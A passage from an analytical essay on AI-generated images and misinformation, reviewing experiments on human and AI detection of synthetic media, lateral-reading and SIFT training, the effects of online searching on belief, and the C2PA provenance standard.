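Appert needed a studio, actors and a lot of skilled handwork for every scene, whereas an image generator needs only a one-sentence prompt. Sorell (2022) argues in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* that technical quality isn't the main reason people believe visual misinformation, and that wide availability may raise deeper issues. AI fakes also get disproportionate attention. Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among the 1% of posts with the most engagement as among image posts overall, while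 miscaptioned images were 0.91 times as common.

Many of these fakes may not matter much. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* examined 112 AI fakes that people in Britain saw between January 2025 and March 2026. It judged that 94 were substantively misleading, but that 66 had little or no potential to cause specific harms such as unrest or financial loss. The sample isn't representative, so it can't be used to estimate what proportion of all AI fakes is harmless.

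People who share Habgood-Coote's view can answer that all of this is still a matter of degree. *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography*, a Cardiff University blog post that makes the same argument, describes deepfakes as the latest episode in a long debate about manipulation, and cites the absence of the collapse people predicted in 2018 as evidence for this view. But that is weak evidence, because convincing deepfakes were hard to make for years. In 2023 Habgood-Coote could still point to a deepfake of Ukraine's president whose head sat off-centre on its neck.

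A change of degree can also be very large, as the invented earthquake example in the previous section showed.

Habgood-Coote proposes making "deepfake" a term of criticism that communities use against people who pass fakes off as real, as the press did with the word "fake". There is an online precedent from 2014, when Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing to call out Twitter accounts whose owners were pretending to be Black. Other proposals include banning forums, removing the money from deepfake pornography, and taking down open-source tools. Taking down tools has become much harder, because people can keep and share video models they have already downloaded.

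The comparison with the press is weakest for anonymous posters, the case that matters most. Tucher's photographers had names, employers and rivals, so they could lose work if they were accused of faking, while an anonymous poster loses nothing.

Viewers can respond to the risk of fakes by trusting only pictures from reputable publishers. Habgood-Coote notes that Rini could take this as a concession, because a viewer who has to ask who sent a video is already treating it much like testimony. Habgood-Coote also warns against simply defending established institutions, whose own practices have misrepresented people. For example, until the 1980s, manufacturers and printers calibrated colour film for white skin, and it often hid dark faces in shadow.

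The response has another problem, which the history of faked photographs doesn't address. Appert and the Evening Graphic's picture staff were professionals. Because faking took skill, a passer-by's snapshot could be good evidence even if no institution vouched for it. That protection came from the limits of the technology rather than from a social rule, and the passer-by's photograph loses the most value as evidence when anyone can make a picture of a fallen bridge.

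## What experiments show about each medium

Fallis assumes that viewers can't tell fakes from genuine items. Researchers have tested this assumption many times, mostly with one design. Participants see or hear items, typically half genuine and half made by AI, and say which are fake. Anyone who guesses will be right about 50% of the time, which researchers call chance.

Participants in these experiments usually can't search for an item, ask who posted it or look for another view of the same scene, so the experiments measure detection rather than verification. They test whether synthetic pictures are harder to recognise than synthetic text. The evidence that they are is weak, and some of it suggests the opposite. People often confuse this claim with the argument that a sentence is easier to look up than a picture, which the experiments don't test.

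### The pooled results

The largest summary is *As good as chance*, a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of earlier ones) of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Participants judged 62% of audio items correctly, 57% of videos, 53% of images and 52% of texts. The uncertainty is much larger than the one-point gap between images and text, with plausible ranges of 42% to 65% for images and 37% to 66% for text. The ranges for all four media include 50%, so the pooled data don't show which medium is hardest, or even that people do better than guessing in any of them.

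Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 that gave 34 estimates of accuracy. People did reliably better than chance in all three estimates for voice, three of the seven for images, and two of the 24 for text. At face value, text is by far the hardest medium to judge.

The counting method exaggerates the difference. Ramos calculated the uncertainty of each estimate from the number of raters, regardless of how many items each rater judged. Of the 21 text studies, 12 had 21 raters or fewer, while the smallest image study had 34 and the smallest voice study had 36. In one text study, two poetry critics both identified an AI poem, but with two raters the range of uncertainty reaches down to 34%, so the study doesn't count as better than chance. A study in which two raters recognised AI-written application statements with 97% and 99% accuracy doesn't count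 either.

Small samples don't fully explain the low accuracy. In two larger text studies, 151 consumers got 53% right on restaurant reviews, and 60 trainee teachers got 49.9% right on school essays. The value of both kinds of writing depends on who wrote them.

### Several media in one experiment

Pooled studies compare different people judging different things. A few teams have instead tested several media with one method, and they disagree.

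*A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries* (Frank, Herbert and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 3,002 people in the United States, Germany and China, each of whom judged about 30 items in a single medium. Accuracy was lowest on images, at 49% in the United States, 46% in Germany and 50% in China, compared with 52%, 54% and 52% on short news articles. Accuracy was highest on audio only in Germany, at 59%, where the synthetic voices sounded robotic. American and German participants rated the synthetic faces as human more often than the real ones.

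In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024) showed 1,276 people a mock social media feed. Accuracy was again lowest for images (49.4%), followed by silent video (50.7%), audio (53.7%) and video with sound (54.5%). The study did not test text. Participants recognised 64.6% of the genuine items but only 38.8% of those with synthetic content, so most of their mistakes were accepting fakes.

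Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*. They used 32 speeches by Donald Trump and Joe Biden, half of them fabricated, and randomly varied the format in which each participant received each speech. Accuracy was 57% for transcripts, 64% for silent video, 81% for audio and 86% for video with sound. Someone reading a transcript can judge only whether the words sound like the speaker, while audio and video add the voice and lip movements.

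This is the clearest evidence that text can be the hardest medium to judge unaided, although outside the laboratory a reader could search for the quotation.

### Why the rankings disagree

Results depend heavily on which generator made the fakes. Frank and colleagues used faces from StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five generators and found StyleGAN2's the hardest to judge. Before training, participants were right about 57% of the time on StyleGAN2 faces, 78% on faces made through OpenAI's GPT-5, and 89% on faces from Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in 2024.

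Newer synthetic images aren't always harder to spot. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the polished, idealised look of images from the two newer systems, which untrained people notice at a glance. StyleGAN2's mistakes are smaller, such as earrings that don't match. A survey that used Stable Diffusion faces in 2022 might have ranked images as the easiest medium in which to spot fakes.

Results also depend on how researchers select their samples. Frank and colleagues took their faces from an earlier project whose researchers had checked each one for visible faults, but picked their synthetic articles at random from a larger set. This biased the comparison towards finding images harder to identify than text. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, Pavão (2025) ran each prompt several times in the image generator Midjourney and kept the most realistic portraits. The 165 users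 got only 54% right. Pavão defends this selection by arguing that people who post synthetic portraits also pick their best attempts. That is reasonable, but results for hand-picked images can't be compared directly with results for first attempts.

Results within one medium can differ by more than the ten points that separate the best and worst media in the meta-analysis. In *Synthetic Realities*, Sarfraz, Mubashar Karim and Kim (2026) asked 87 people to judge video clips. Participants recognised 79% of the clips that a generator had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those it had made from a written prompt. In *What you see is not what you get anymore*, Högemann, Betke and Thomas tested 104 people on images of landscapes, buildings and interiors. Participants caught 64% of the synthetic images overall, but 29% of those from one model, FLUX.1-dev.

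Subject matter also affects the results. In Cooke and colleagues' test, accuracy was 47% on faces and 55% on landscapes. Groh and colleagues used two of the most familiar voices in the world, which probably helped listeners.

The advantage of voice may also be shrinking. Groh and colleagues first used actors to imitate the presidents, then a text-to-speech system trained on the presidents' voices. Accuracy on audio alone fell from 81% in the first experiment to 65% in a later one with synthetic voices, while accuracy on transcripts barely changed. Participants in the later experiment were also no longer told whether they had been right, so the voices may not explain the whole drop. *Real or Synthetic?* (Klein, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) found that 36 observers did best when they could use visual cues and worst with sound alone.

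None of these experiments used the image generators that OpenAI released in September and November 2026.

### Photographs offered as evidence

Most image experiments use faces or scenery, but people who settle disputes look at dented cars, mouldy food and receipts. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of this kind and had an AI model describe each one. From these descriptions, six image generators produced 1,200 synthetic counterparts. The descriptions specified the flaws of real evidence photographs, such as poor lighting and clutter, which may be why the synthetic pictures lacked the polish that gave away the faces in Guo and colleagues' test.

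In one experiment, 136 lay viewers each judged ten real and ten synthetic pictures and were right 64.8% of the time. Four AI models judged the same set.

| Generator | Synthetic pictures that lay viewers caught | Synthetic pictures that the AI models caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% |
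| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% |

Viewers did slightly better than chance at spotting images from Flux-2-Max and Gemini-3-Pro-Image, although Tan and colleagues describe the results as no better than chance. Viewers wrongly flagged 35.8% of the real photographs as synthetic, and they flagged a slightly higher share of the synthetic images. If they had seen no difference, the two rates would have been about equal.

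Receipts caused the most false alarms. Viewers judged 51% of the real ones to be fake, often because of creases, warping or uneven alignment, which are normal on thermal paper. They missed 29% of the fake receipts, compared with 35% of all fakes, so they seem to have been suspicious of receipts in general.

The AI models made the opposite mistake. They never called a real photograph synthetic, but on average they missed more than half of the synthetic ones. Their overall accuracy was between 42% and 64%, which looks worse than people's mainly because six-sevenths of the pictures they judged were synthetic. With real and synthetic pictures weighted equally, the models scored between 66% and 79%, all above the lay viewers, though some only slightly.

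People and models also made different mistakes. One synthetic picture showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. All four models accepted it as real, with high confidence, because the lighting and textures looked natural. A human participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt toast that way. But on 15% of the pictures, most people and most models were wrong.

The three purpose-built detection tools that Tan and colleagues tried did worst of all, catching 0%, 1.2% and 9.2% of the synthetic pictures. In *Is this real?*, however, a trained network far outperformed people on face images. Detectors can be excellent on material like their training data and useless elsewhere. In an extreme example from *Warning*, a 2023 study of fake speech, detectors were perfect under familiar conditions and worse than guessing under unfamiliar ones.

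### Readers who write with AI

Some people are very good at recognising machine-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid annotators to read 300 non-fiction articles, half from American publications and half by AI models. Each AI article had the same title and subtitle as a human one, so annotators could not identify the AI articles by topic.

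Four annotators who rarely or never used AI for writing caught 56.7% of the AI-generated articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human-written ones, which is close to guessing. Five who often used AI for writing or editing caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged about 4%. Their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles. These five had no training for the task and received no feedback.

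The inexperienced readers treated any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. The experienced ones knew which words the models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", and recognised formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings. As a group, they still caught articles that had been reworded to hide these signs, although one member caught only 17% of the articles from OpenAI's o1-pro and none of those that the researchers had disguised as human writing.

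Five people are a small sample, and o1-pro, the newest model in the test, is nearly two years old. But the image experiments show no similar effect of experience. Högemann and colleagues found that people who used AI tools were not significantly better at spotting synthetic pictures, and Cooke and colleagues found the same for people who said they knew a lot about synthetic media. The comparison isn't quite fair, because these are looser measures of experience than editing AI text every day. Still, text may be the easier medium for practised readers, even if it is no easier for everyone else.

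### How much one viewer's suspicion is worth

To judge how much to trust a hunch that a picture is synthetic, a viewer can use the chance of flagging a synthetic picture divided by the chance of flagging a real one, which an accuracy rate doesn't provide. Fallis applies the same ratio to videos.

In a test by Pocol and colleagues (2024), reported by Högemann and colleagues, 260 people judged ten real and ten synthetic pictures. They caught 52.6% of the synthetic pictures and wrongly flagged 31.5% of the real ones, so they were 1.67 times as likely to flag a synthetic picture as a real one. If a viewer initially sees a 10% chance that a picture is synthetic, or odds of 1 to 9, a flag multiplies those odds by 1.67 and raises the chance to about 16%.

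Several viewers can do better together if their judgements are independent. Each flag multiplies the odds by 1.67, so getting from even odds to 95% certainty (19 to 1) takes six flags in a row. Five flags give odds of only about 13 to 1, and six give about 22 to 1. The same calculation gives very different results for the other experiments.

| Who judged what | Fakes caught | Genuine items wrongly flagged | A 10% suspicion after one flag | Flags needed to go from even odds to 95% |
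|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lay viewers, pictures (2024 test) | 52.6% | 31.5% | 16% | 6 |
| Lay viewers, evidence photographs | 65.4% | 35.8% | 17% | 5 |
| Lay viewers, evidence photographs from Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 35.8% | 13% | 10 |
| Users of Pavão's site, hand-picked portraits | 51.8% | 44.2% | 12% | 19 |
| Inexperienced readers, articles | 56.7% | 51.7% | 11% | 32 |
| Experienced readers, articles | 92.7% | 4.0% | 72% | 1 |

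The last column is a best case, because six viewers would all flag a synthetic picture only about 2% of the time, and each viewer who calls it real lowers the odds that it is synthetic. With mixed verdicts and the 2024 figures, it would take about 30 independent viewers on average to reach 95%.

Real viewers don't err independently either, because a convincing picture fools most of the people who see it. In Pavão's experiment, the share of users who judged a picture correctly ranged from 26% to 87%, depending on the picture. Tan and colleagues found the same problem among the AI models. If the four models had erred independently, about 10% of the synthetic pictures would have been missed by all four, but 39% were.

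Crowds can still help detect fake speech when enough listeners hear something wrong, but someone judging a voice message alone can't use this method. In *Warning*, a randomly chosen fake clip sounded more suspicious to individual listeners than a randomly chosen genuine one about 74% of the time. Averaging everyone's answers raised this to about 95%.

A flag from an AI model would be much stronger evidence. The best model that Tan and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Flash, caught 57.8% of the synthetic pictures and flagged none of the 200 real ones. That result is consistent with wrongly flagging up to about 1.5% of real pictures. Even at that rate, a flag would raise the probability that a picture is synthetic from 10% to about 81%. But the real photographs came from public collections, and the models may have seen some in training, so they might do worse on a customer's new photograph.

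A detector's failure to flag a picture is very weak evidence that the picture is real. Gemini 3 Flash caught only 14% of the pictures from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, so a picture with a 10% chance of having come from that generator would still have about a 9% chance after Gemini 3 Flash accepted it.

### Whether people believe video more than text

Even if people can't recognise fakes, pictures won't necessarily mislead them more than text does. That depends on whether people trust pictures more, as Cavedon-Taylor thinks they do with photographs.

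Wittenberg and colleagues (2021) compared the same messages as video and as text. According to Groh and colleagues' summary of the results, people were more likely to believe that an event had happened when they saw it on video, but the video was barely more persuasive than the text. A viewer may accept that a politician made a speech and still disagree with it. Rini's backstop depends only on the belief that the event happened, so the experiment supports the idea that recordings have special authority. It gives little support to the fear that video can change people's opinions in a way that text can't.

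Results for fabricated material are mixed. Groh and colleagues describe one experiment in which people found three false news stories more credible as video than as text or audio. Another experiment they describe, with six political deepfakes, found no difference between the media. A deepfake of a Dutch politician was less credible than the genuine video it was based on, and no more persuasive than its text alone. These fakes are several years old, and some viewers noticed unnatural mouth movements, so the results are weak evidence of how people would react to a flawless fake.

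In one experiment, Groh and colleagues took genuine footage of presidents and replaced the voice with an actor's. Participants who only heard the actor identified the impostor about 85% of the time. When they also saw the footage, that fell to about 75%, so the real picture made the false voice more believable. Other researchers have found that a photograph can lead people to believe a false claim even when it provides no evidence for it, which may partly explain why miscaptioned pictures mislead people.

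Most experiments also tell participants to look for fakes, which few people do while scrolling. In a study that Ramos includes, people who knew that their chat partner might be an AI judged correctly whether it was one 85% of the time, compared with 52% for people who had no warning. To avoid prompting suspicion, Groh and colleagues asked 200 people only what came to mind after each speech. They expressed suspicion about only 32% of the deepfake videos with sound and 6% of the genuine ones. For transcripts, the figures were 7% for fakes and 5% for genuine speeches.

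## How far viewers can learn to check for themselves

People who would leave checking to viewers mostly accept that viewers judge an item badly from the item alone. They want viewers to spend less time examining it and more time finding out what others know about it.

### Leaving the page

Wineburg and McGrew (2017), in *Lateral Reading*, watched ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 first-year Stanford students judge live websites. In one task they had up to five minutes each for two articles on school bullying. One came from the American Academy of Pediatrics, which has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The other came from the American College of Pediatricians, a group of a few hundred members that broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Both sites had official-looking logos and mottos.

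Wineburg and McGrew scored each person's conclusions about the College from 0 (wrong) to 2 (specific and correct). The fact-checkers averaged 2, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16. Most students thought the College was the more reliable of the two.

The historians and students tended to stay on a site and study it, while the fact-checkers left almost at once. One fact-checker spent eight seconds on the College's page, searched for the group's name and learned from Wikipedia why its founders had left the Academy. He returned to the article after a minute and twenty seconds, knowing who had published it. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, because the reader moves across browser tabs instead of down the page. Ten fact-checkers are a small sample, and close reading was likely to fail on a site that looked so much like that of a neutral medical body. Still, most of the historians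 didn't think to leave the page, even though they question documents for a living.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy specialist then at Washington State University Vancouver, turned the habit into four steps known as SIFT. In *SIFT (The Four Moves)*, Caulfield (2019) advises readers to stop, investigate the source, find better coverage, and trace claims, quotes and media back to their original context.

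Caulfield's example of a text claim is an article from a Save the Koalas Foundation announcing that koalas are extinct. Stopping means noticing that you don't know the foundation or its reputation. To investigate the source, you look up who runs the foundation and what it wants, which Caulfield thinks should take about sixty seconds. If you don't care about the foundation, you go straight to better coverage and see whether news organisations and zoologists report the same thing. If the article cites a study, you trace the claim by opening the study, which might cover koalas in only one region.

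The same steps work differently on a picture. Northwest History's *The AI Enshittification of Local History* (2026) describes a historian's attempt to trace a Facebook photograph of a Native American family in front of a sweeping landscape. Investigating the source didn't help much, because many Facebook pages had shared the picture and identified the family variously as Spokane, Flathead or Apache. An image search on a phone found only one result outside Facebook, a Pinterest post captioned "Spokane group - 1899". It showed the same family in a yard with a white picket fence.

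The blogger concluded that the version with the fence was the original, because the landscape fits a stereotype and the fence doesn't. This inference is sensible but relies on knowing what people tend to fake. The Pinterest post gave no source either, so the blogger had to search again with the better copy.

Any of the last three steps might settle the koala claim. Checking the photograph depended almost entirely on tracing, which worked because someone had put an older copy online. "Investigate the source" also works only when other people have written about the source, and the Facebook user who posted the Saltwater Creek picture doesn't have a Wikipedia page.

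### What the lessons achieve

Lateral reading has better experimental support than most advice about misinformation. *Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025) pooled 64 controlled studies of lessons in judging sources, with 17,120 participants. The average effect was 0.42 standard deviations. Lateral reading had the largest effect of the four approaches compared, at 0.55, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 71% of untrained people.

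The results vary a lot between studies. Fendt and colleagues estimate that a new study of lateral reading could plausibly find anything from a modest negative effect (-0.34) to a very large positive one (1.44). Across all four approaches, lessons changed how people searched (0.51) more than they improved their judgements of credibility (0.29). An effect of 0.29 means that the average trained person judged credibility better than about 61% of untrained people.

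Longer courses in ordinary classrooms can work. In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues, 2021), high school teachers in one urban district taught six one-hour lessons over three months, and their students became significantly better at judging the credibility of online material.

The gains from short lessons may not last. *Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) reports a trial in which some of 2,666 German adults learned to check a news outlet by lateral reading and others learned to search for a specific claim. Both groups got slightly better at telling true from false, though not every gain was statistically clear. Two weeks later, their advantage over the control group was no longer detectable, partly because everyone had improved, including the control group. Uppsala University's *Source criticism in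 school requires more than isolated interventions* (2025) reports that short lessons had no long-term effect on 459 Swedish students. However, *Debunking "Fake News" on Social Media* (Berger, Kerkhof and colleagues, 2023) reports that a brief lesson still helped after two weeks.

The effect of a lesson also depends on what it teaches. *Differential Effects of Digital Media Literacy Interventions*, an experiment with 1,336 people, compared lessons on cues within an item, such as odd formatting, with lessons on consulting outside sources. People who learned the cues became more sceptical of both true and false news, while those who learned to consult outside sources believed true news more and false news less.

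Nearly all of this evidence concerns websites and news articles. It supports the claim that people can learn to check text by consulting other sources, but is much less informative about whether they can learn to check a stranger's photograph.

In a survey of more than 1,000 Americans aged 13 to 18, reported by DLN News in 2025, eight in ten said they saw conspiracy theories on social media every week, but only 39% had been taught to evaluate such claims.

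### Learning to spot synthetic pictures

Other training teaches viewers to spot telltale faults in the picture itself. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*, tested this on 32 US government analysts. Each judged 40 pictures, attended a 30-minute presentation by an expert, then judged 40 more. The presentation covered impossible anatomy, plastic-looking textures, objects that couldn't work, wrong shadows and scenes that made no cultural or historical sense. Half the analysts saw the two sets of pictures in the opposite order, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets wouldn't be mistaken for an effect of the training.

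Accuracy rose from 72% to 81%. Most of the gain came from real photographs, on which the analysts improved by 14 points. This implies that they improved by only about 4 points on synthetic ones. The estimates are imprecise because the sample was 32 people, and the true gain on real photographs could be anywhere from about 1 to 28 points.

Kamali and colleagues describe two earlier studies in which training helped people catch synthetic faces but made them worse at judging real ones. In a trial by Chen and colleagues, accuracy rose by nearly 20 points on synthetic faces and fell by 5 on real ones. The other study, *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* (Gray, Davis and colleagues, 2025), trained ordinary people as well as "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering faces.

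A gain of 9 points may be more useful than a gain of 20. If a lay viewer in Pocol and colleagues' 2024 test flags a picture that had a 10% chance of being synthetic, that chance should rise to 16%. It would rise to 18% if training changed the lay viewers' results as it did in Chen and colleagues' trial, and to about 27% if they improved as the analysts did. Viewers who flag fewer genuine pictures give much more useful warnings, even if they catch hardly any more fakes.

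The other problem is that the faults change. Guo and colleagues examined 100 faces from each of five generators and recorded how many showed each visible fault.

| Fault | StyleGAN2 (2020) | StyleGAN3 (2021) | GRAM-HD (2023) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teeth of the wrong number or shape | 1–20% | 20–50% | 20–50% | none | none |
| Skin with an abnormal pattern | 1–20% | over 50% | over 50% | over 50% | none |
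| Hair that merges with the skin | 20–50% | over 50% | 20–50% | 20–50% | 1–20% |
| Skin that is too smooth | none | none | none | over 50% | 1–20% |
| Hair that is too smooth | none | none | 1–20% | 20–50% | 20–50% |

A different person labelled each generator's faces, so small differences between generators may reflect the labellers, although a co-author reviewed all the labels. The larger pattern is clear, and a viewer who learned in 2023 to count teeth would get no help from that check on faces from the two newest systems.

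Training improved most of the groups in Guo and colleagues' study, and the 342 people who came back five months later had not become significantly worse. But lessons about one generator usually helped more than general lessons, and a viewer seldom knows which generator made a picture. The follow-up shows that people remember the faults they were taught to spot, but this doesn't help them if a new generator doesn't make those faults. OpenAI has released two newer image models since the one in the table.

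The best-known clue, malformed hands, has also become unreliable. According to GIJN, it helped people expose the fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest in 2023 but no longer worked reliably by 2025.

People can also find faults that aren't there. Lichtenberg (2026), in *6.7 million people thought they were ripping apart an AI-generated Monet painting*, describes social media users who mistook a genuine Monet for an AI-generated image. They confidently said that it lacked "coherent composition" and that its colours were muddled.

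### When searching makes people more credulous

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) provides the most serious evidence against sending viewers elsewhere to check what they see. In its five experiments, Americans judged whether popular news articles were true, mostly within two or three days of publication, and some were encouraged or required to search online first. Panels of professional fact-checkers supplied the right answers. In the second, third and fourth experiments, the same people judged each article before and after searching.

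| Experiment | Change in the share who rated false articles true | Change in the share who rated true articles true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New articles, separate groups | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. New articles, same people | +7.1 | +2.1 (unclear) |
| 3. The same articles, three to six months later | +6.6 | +4.7 |
| 4. Articles on COVID-19 | +6.7 | +3.0 (unclear) |
| 5. New articles, Google search required | +10.7 | +15 |

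In the first experiment, the share of false articles rated true rose from about 30% to 36%. In the second, 17.6% of people who had rated a false article as false changed their answer to true after searching, while only 5.8% of those who had rated it true changed to false.

Searching made people more willing to believe nearly everything they read. That helps when most of it is true, as it usually is, but in three of the five experiments searching raised belief in false articles more than in true ones.

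In the fifth experiment a browser extension recorded what Google returned, and the recordings suggest a reason. False stories are often about topics that only unreliable sites have covered, which researchers call data voids. One false article warned of an "engineered famine". An unreliable site appeared in the results for 63% of searches containing both words, but for none of those containing "famine" without "engineered". About 9% of searches repeated the article's headline or web address, and 77% of these returned at least one unreliable source, compared with 21% of the others.

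A teacher of lateral reading can reply that these people searched badly. They took their search terms from the article they were checking, and nobody had taught them to ask who published it. The recordings partly support this, because people who saw only very reliable results were no more likely to believe false articles than people who didn't search. But they were no less likely to believe them either. This comparison is also weaker evidence than the main experiments, because people who get good search results may differ in other ways.

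Some evidence points the other way. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people rated the content of false videos as less credible after searching the internet (1.9 on average, down from 2.2). But they had found the videos fairly unconvincing to begin with, and the study compared each person's ratings only with their own earlier ones. The five experiments by Aslett and colleagues are much larger and agree with one another, so they deserve more weight.

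For pictures, the risk comes partly from the search method. A reverse image search uses the picture itself as the query, much as a pasted headline does, so it tends to return other people's uses of that picture. For the family photograph, it returned mostly Facebook pages with contradictory captions, and the one useful result was far down the list.

### Asking a chatbot

A chatbot can do much of this searching for the viewer, and it can also inspect the picture itself. These abilities need separate tests, and most tests so far have measured inspection.

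In the bachelor's thesis *Can AI and Media Literacy Guidance Improve AI-Generated Content Detection?*, Tudor (2026) had GPT-5.5 play 20 young adults and judge texts and images. The personas were right 85.75% of the time, and 94.25% after Tudor gave them written tips. These scores are high compared with human ones, but all 20 personas were the same model, and Tudor used different texts before and after the tips. The synthetic images came from systems that are years old, such as DALL-E 3 and Midjourney v6. The AI models that Tan and colleagues tested missed nearly all the fakes from the best generator, so chatbots, like trained viewers, seem to struggle with pictures from new systems.

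Finding sources is the more promising use of a chatbot, though it can attach a real news report to a fake picture, as Google's search tool did after the Huntingdon train attack. Caulfield designed an AI checking tool, Deep Background, for this sort of problem. *Deep Background GPT Released* explains that the tool's prompt makes the model show its work, leaves users to decide how much of it to check, and lets them ask for "another round", in which the model checks its own fact-check. AACE's interview with Caulfield, *AI is less like programming and more like spreadsheets*, reports that in Caulfield's own tests, models using the prompt reached better conclusions and invented less.

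Caulfield has since proposed three steps for AI, "get it in, track it down, follow up", to go with SIFT's four. The second step matters most here. *SIFT for AI* describes a workshop that Caulfield asked to check a report that chocolate improves memory. The participants went beyond the chatbot's answer, following its link to a news site and then to the scientific paper, whose highlights mentioned flavanols (compounds found in cocoa) but not chocolate.

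Viewers can trace a claim about research to a paper, but a stranger's photograph of a collapsed bridge may lead back only to the stranger's first post. In that case, even a chatbot that searches well can't establish whether the bridge fell.

### What training cannot supply

Even a perfectly trained viewer has limited time. Caulfield's project page for *SIFT* says the method often takes under 30 seconds. At 30 seconds each, checking 100 posts a day would take 50 minutes. It would take more than two hours at the pace of the fact-checker who took a minute and twenty seconds. People usually move through web pages quickly. Wineburg and McGrew cite a study in which visitors spent 70 seconds or less on 80% of the pages they opened. AI can do some of the work, but Caulfield still spent a long weekend using it to check 50 claims in a US government health report.

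Viewers must therefore choose what to check, and it is better to choose by what depends on the answer than by what looks suspicious, because a convincing fake gives no reason for suspicion. SIFT's first step includes something like this. Caulfield tells readers to remember their purpose and says a quick look at the publication's reputation is probably enough for someone who only wants to repost an article. A person about to send money because of a voice message ought to do much more.

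Other limits come from missing information rather than inattention. More practice won't help a viewer who needs coverage that nobody has written yet, the original file of a compressed video, or the name of a witness.

The last limit is that viewers who check something against other sources have to trust those sources. In "Epistemic Dependence" (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, or even being able to understand that evidence, if they have good reason to think somebody else has it. His example was a physics paper with 99 authors. None of them could have done the whole experiment alone, so they had to rely on one another too. Hardwig concluded that it can be irrational to insist on thinking everything through for yourself.

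Lateral reading is a clear case of this dependence. The fact-checker who left the College's page after eight seconds relied on Wikipedia, whose editors relied on a newspaper and on civil-rights groups, and he never investigated the College's founding himself. Fendt and colleagues define lateral reading as judging a source mainly by the verdicts of third parties. Viewers who check for themselves in this way still have to trust other people.

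### Choosing whom to rely on

The educators reply that they aim to teach people whom to rely on, not to make them independent. Everyone has to rely on others for most of what they know, and people can get better at choosing whom to trust. Caulfield wants readers to know whether an article about milk comes from the dairy industry, and whether one about economics comes from a Nobel laureate, but adds that the laureate may be wrong and the industry right. Readers should also know what the consensus is, though they needn't accept it.

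This reply fits the evidence better than the idea that viewers can learn to spot fakes. Facts about who runs an organisation stay true much longer than facts about how a generator draws teeth. The German trial tested the skill the educators describe. Lateral reading lowered people's trust in untrustworthy outlets, and searching for claims raised their trust in trustworthy ones, but the gains were small and the researchers couldn't detect them two weeks later. The reply also explains why the fact-checkers beat the historians. The fact-checkers asked people who already knew. In Kappan, an education magazine, the Stanford researchers note that none of them used a checklist or asked the kinds of questions that checklists recommend.

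The reply works less well for a photograph with no named source. A reader choosing between the Academy and the College can tell the two organisations apart with a minute's search. A viewer who sees a stranger's picture of a fallen bridge can learn to look for a reliable report or the council's webcam, but this helps only if somebody dependable has already reported on that bridge or the council has installed a camera there.

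## How provenance standards attach proof to a file

When a passer-by photographs a fallen bridge minutes after the crash, viewers have no news report, webcam footage or earlier copy to check the photograph against. If the photograph carried its own proof, they could check it without waiting for other sources. Camera makers, software companies and publishers have spent several years designing such proof.

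Provenance tools began as a way to defend real recordings. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that the human rights group WITNESS and its partners started building them fifteen years ago, when people kept dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. This was an example of the liar's dividend years before deepfakes existed.

Publishers have a similar reason to use provenance standards. Quinn (2025), who runs the IPTC, which sets technical standards for the press, writes in *C2PA and Media Provenance updates* that "proving what's real is easier than detecting what's fake". Quinn describes detection as an arms race with no end in sight. A detector has to keep up with each new generator, but a signature check doesn't depend on what the picture looks like, so better generators don't make it less reliable.

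The check also costs viewers very little time, because software could run it on every post as it loaded.

Microsoft researcher Paquin (2025) adds that it is more useful to know where a picture came from, who made it, and how they changed it than whether it involved AI, because ordinary editing tools now include AI by default. Paquin compares the signed record to the label in a piece of clothing.

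### One photograph from camera to newspaper

The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has more than 300 members, including Adobe, Google and Microsoft. The standard defines Content Credentials, which are signed provenance data. Leica released the first consumer camera to support them in October 2023, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) lists later models from Canon and Nikon, and Google's Pixel 10 phone. Young, Vaughan and their colleagues work for Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA.

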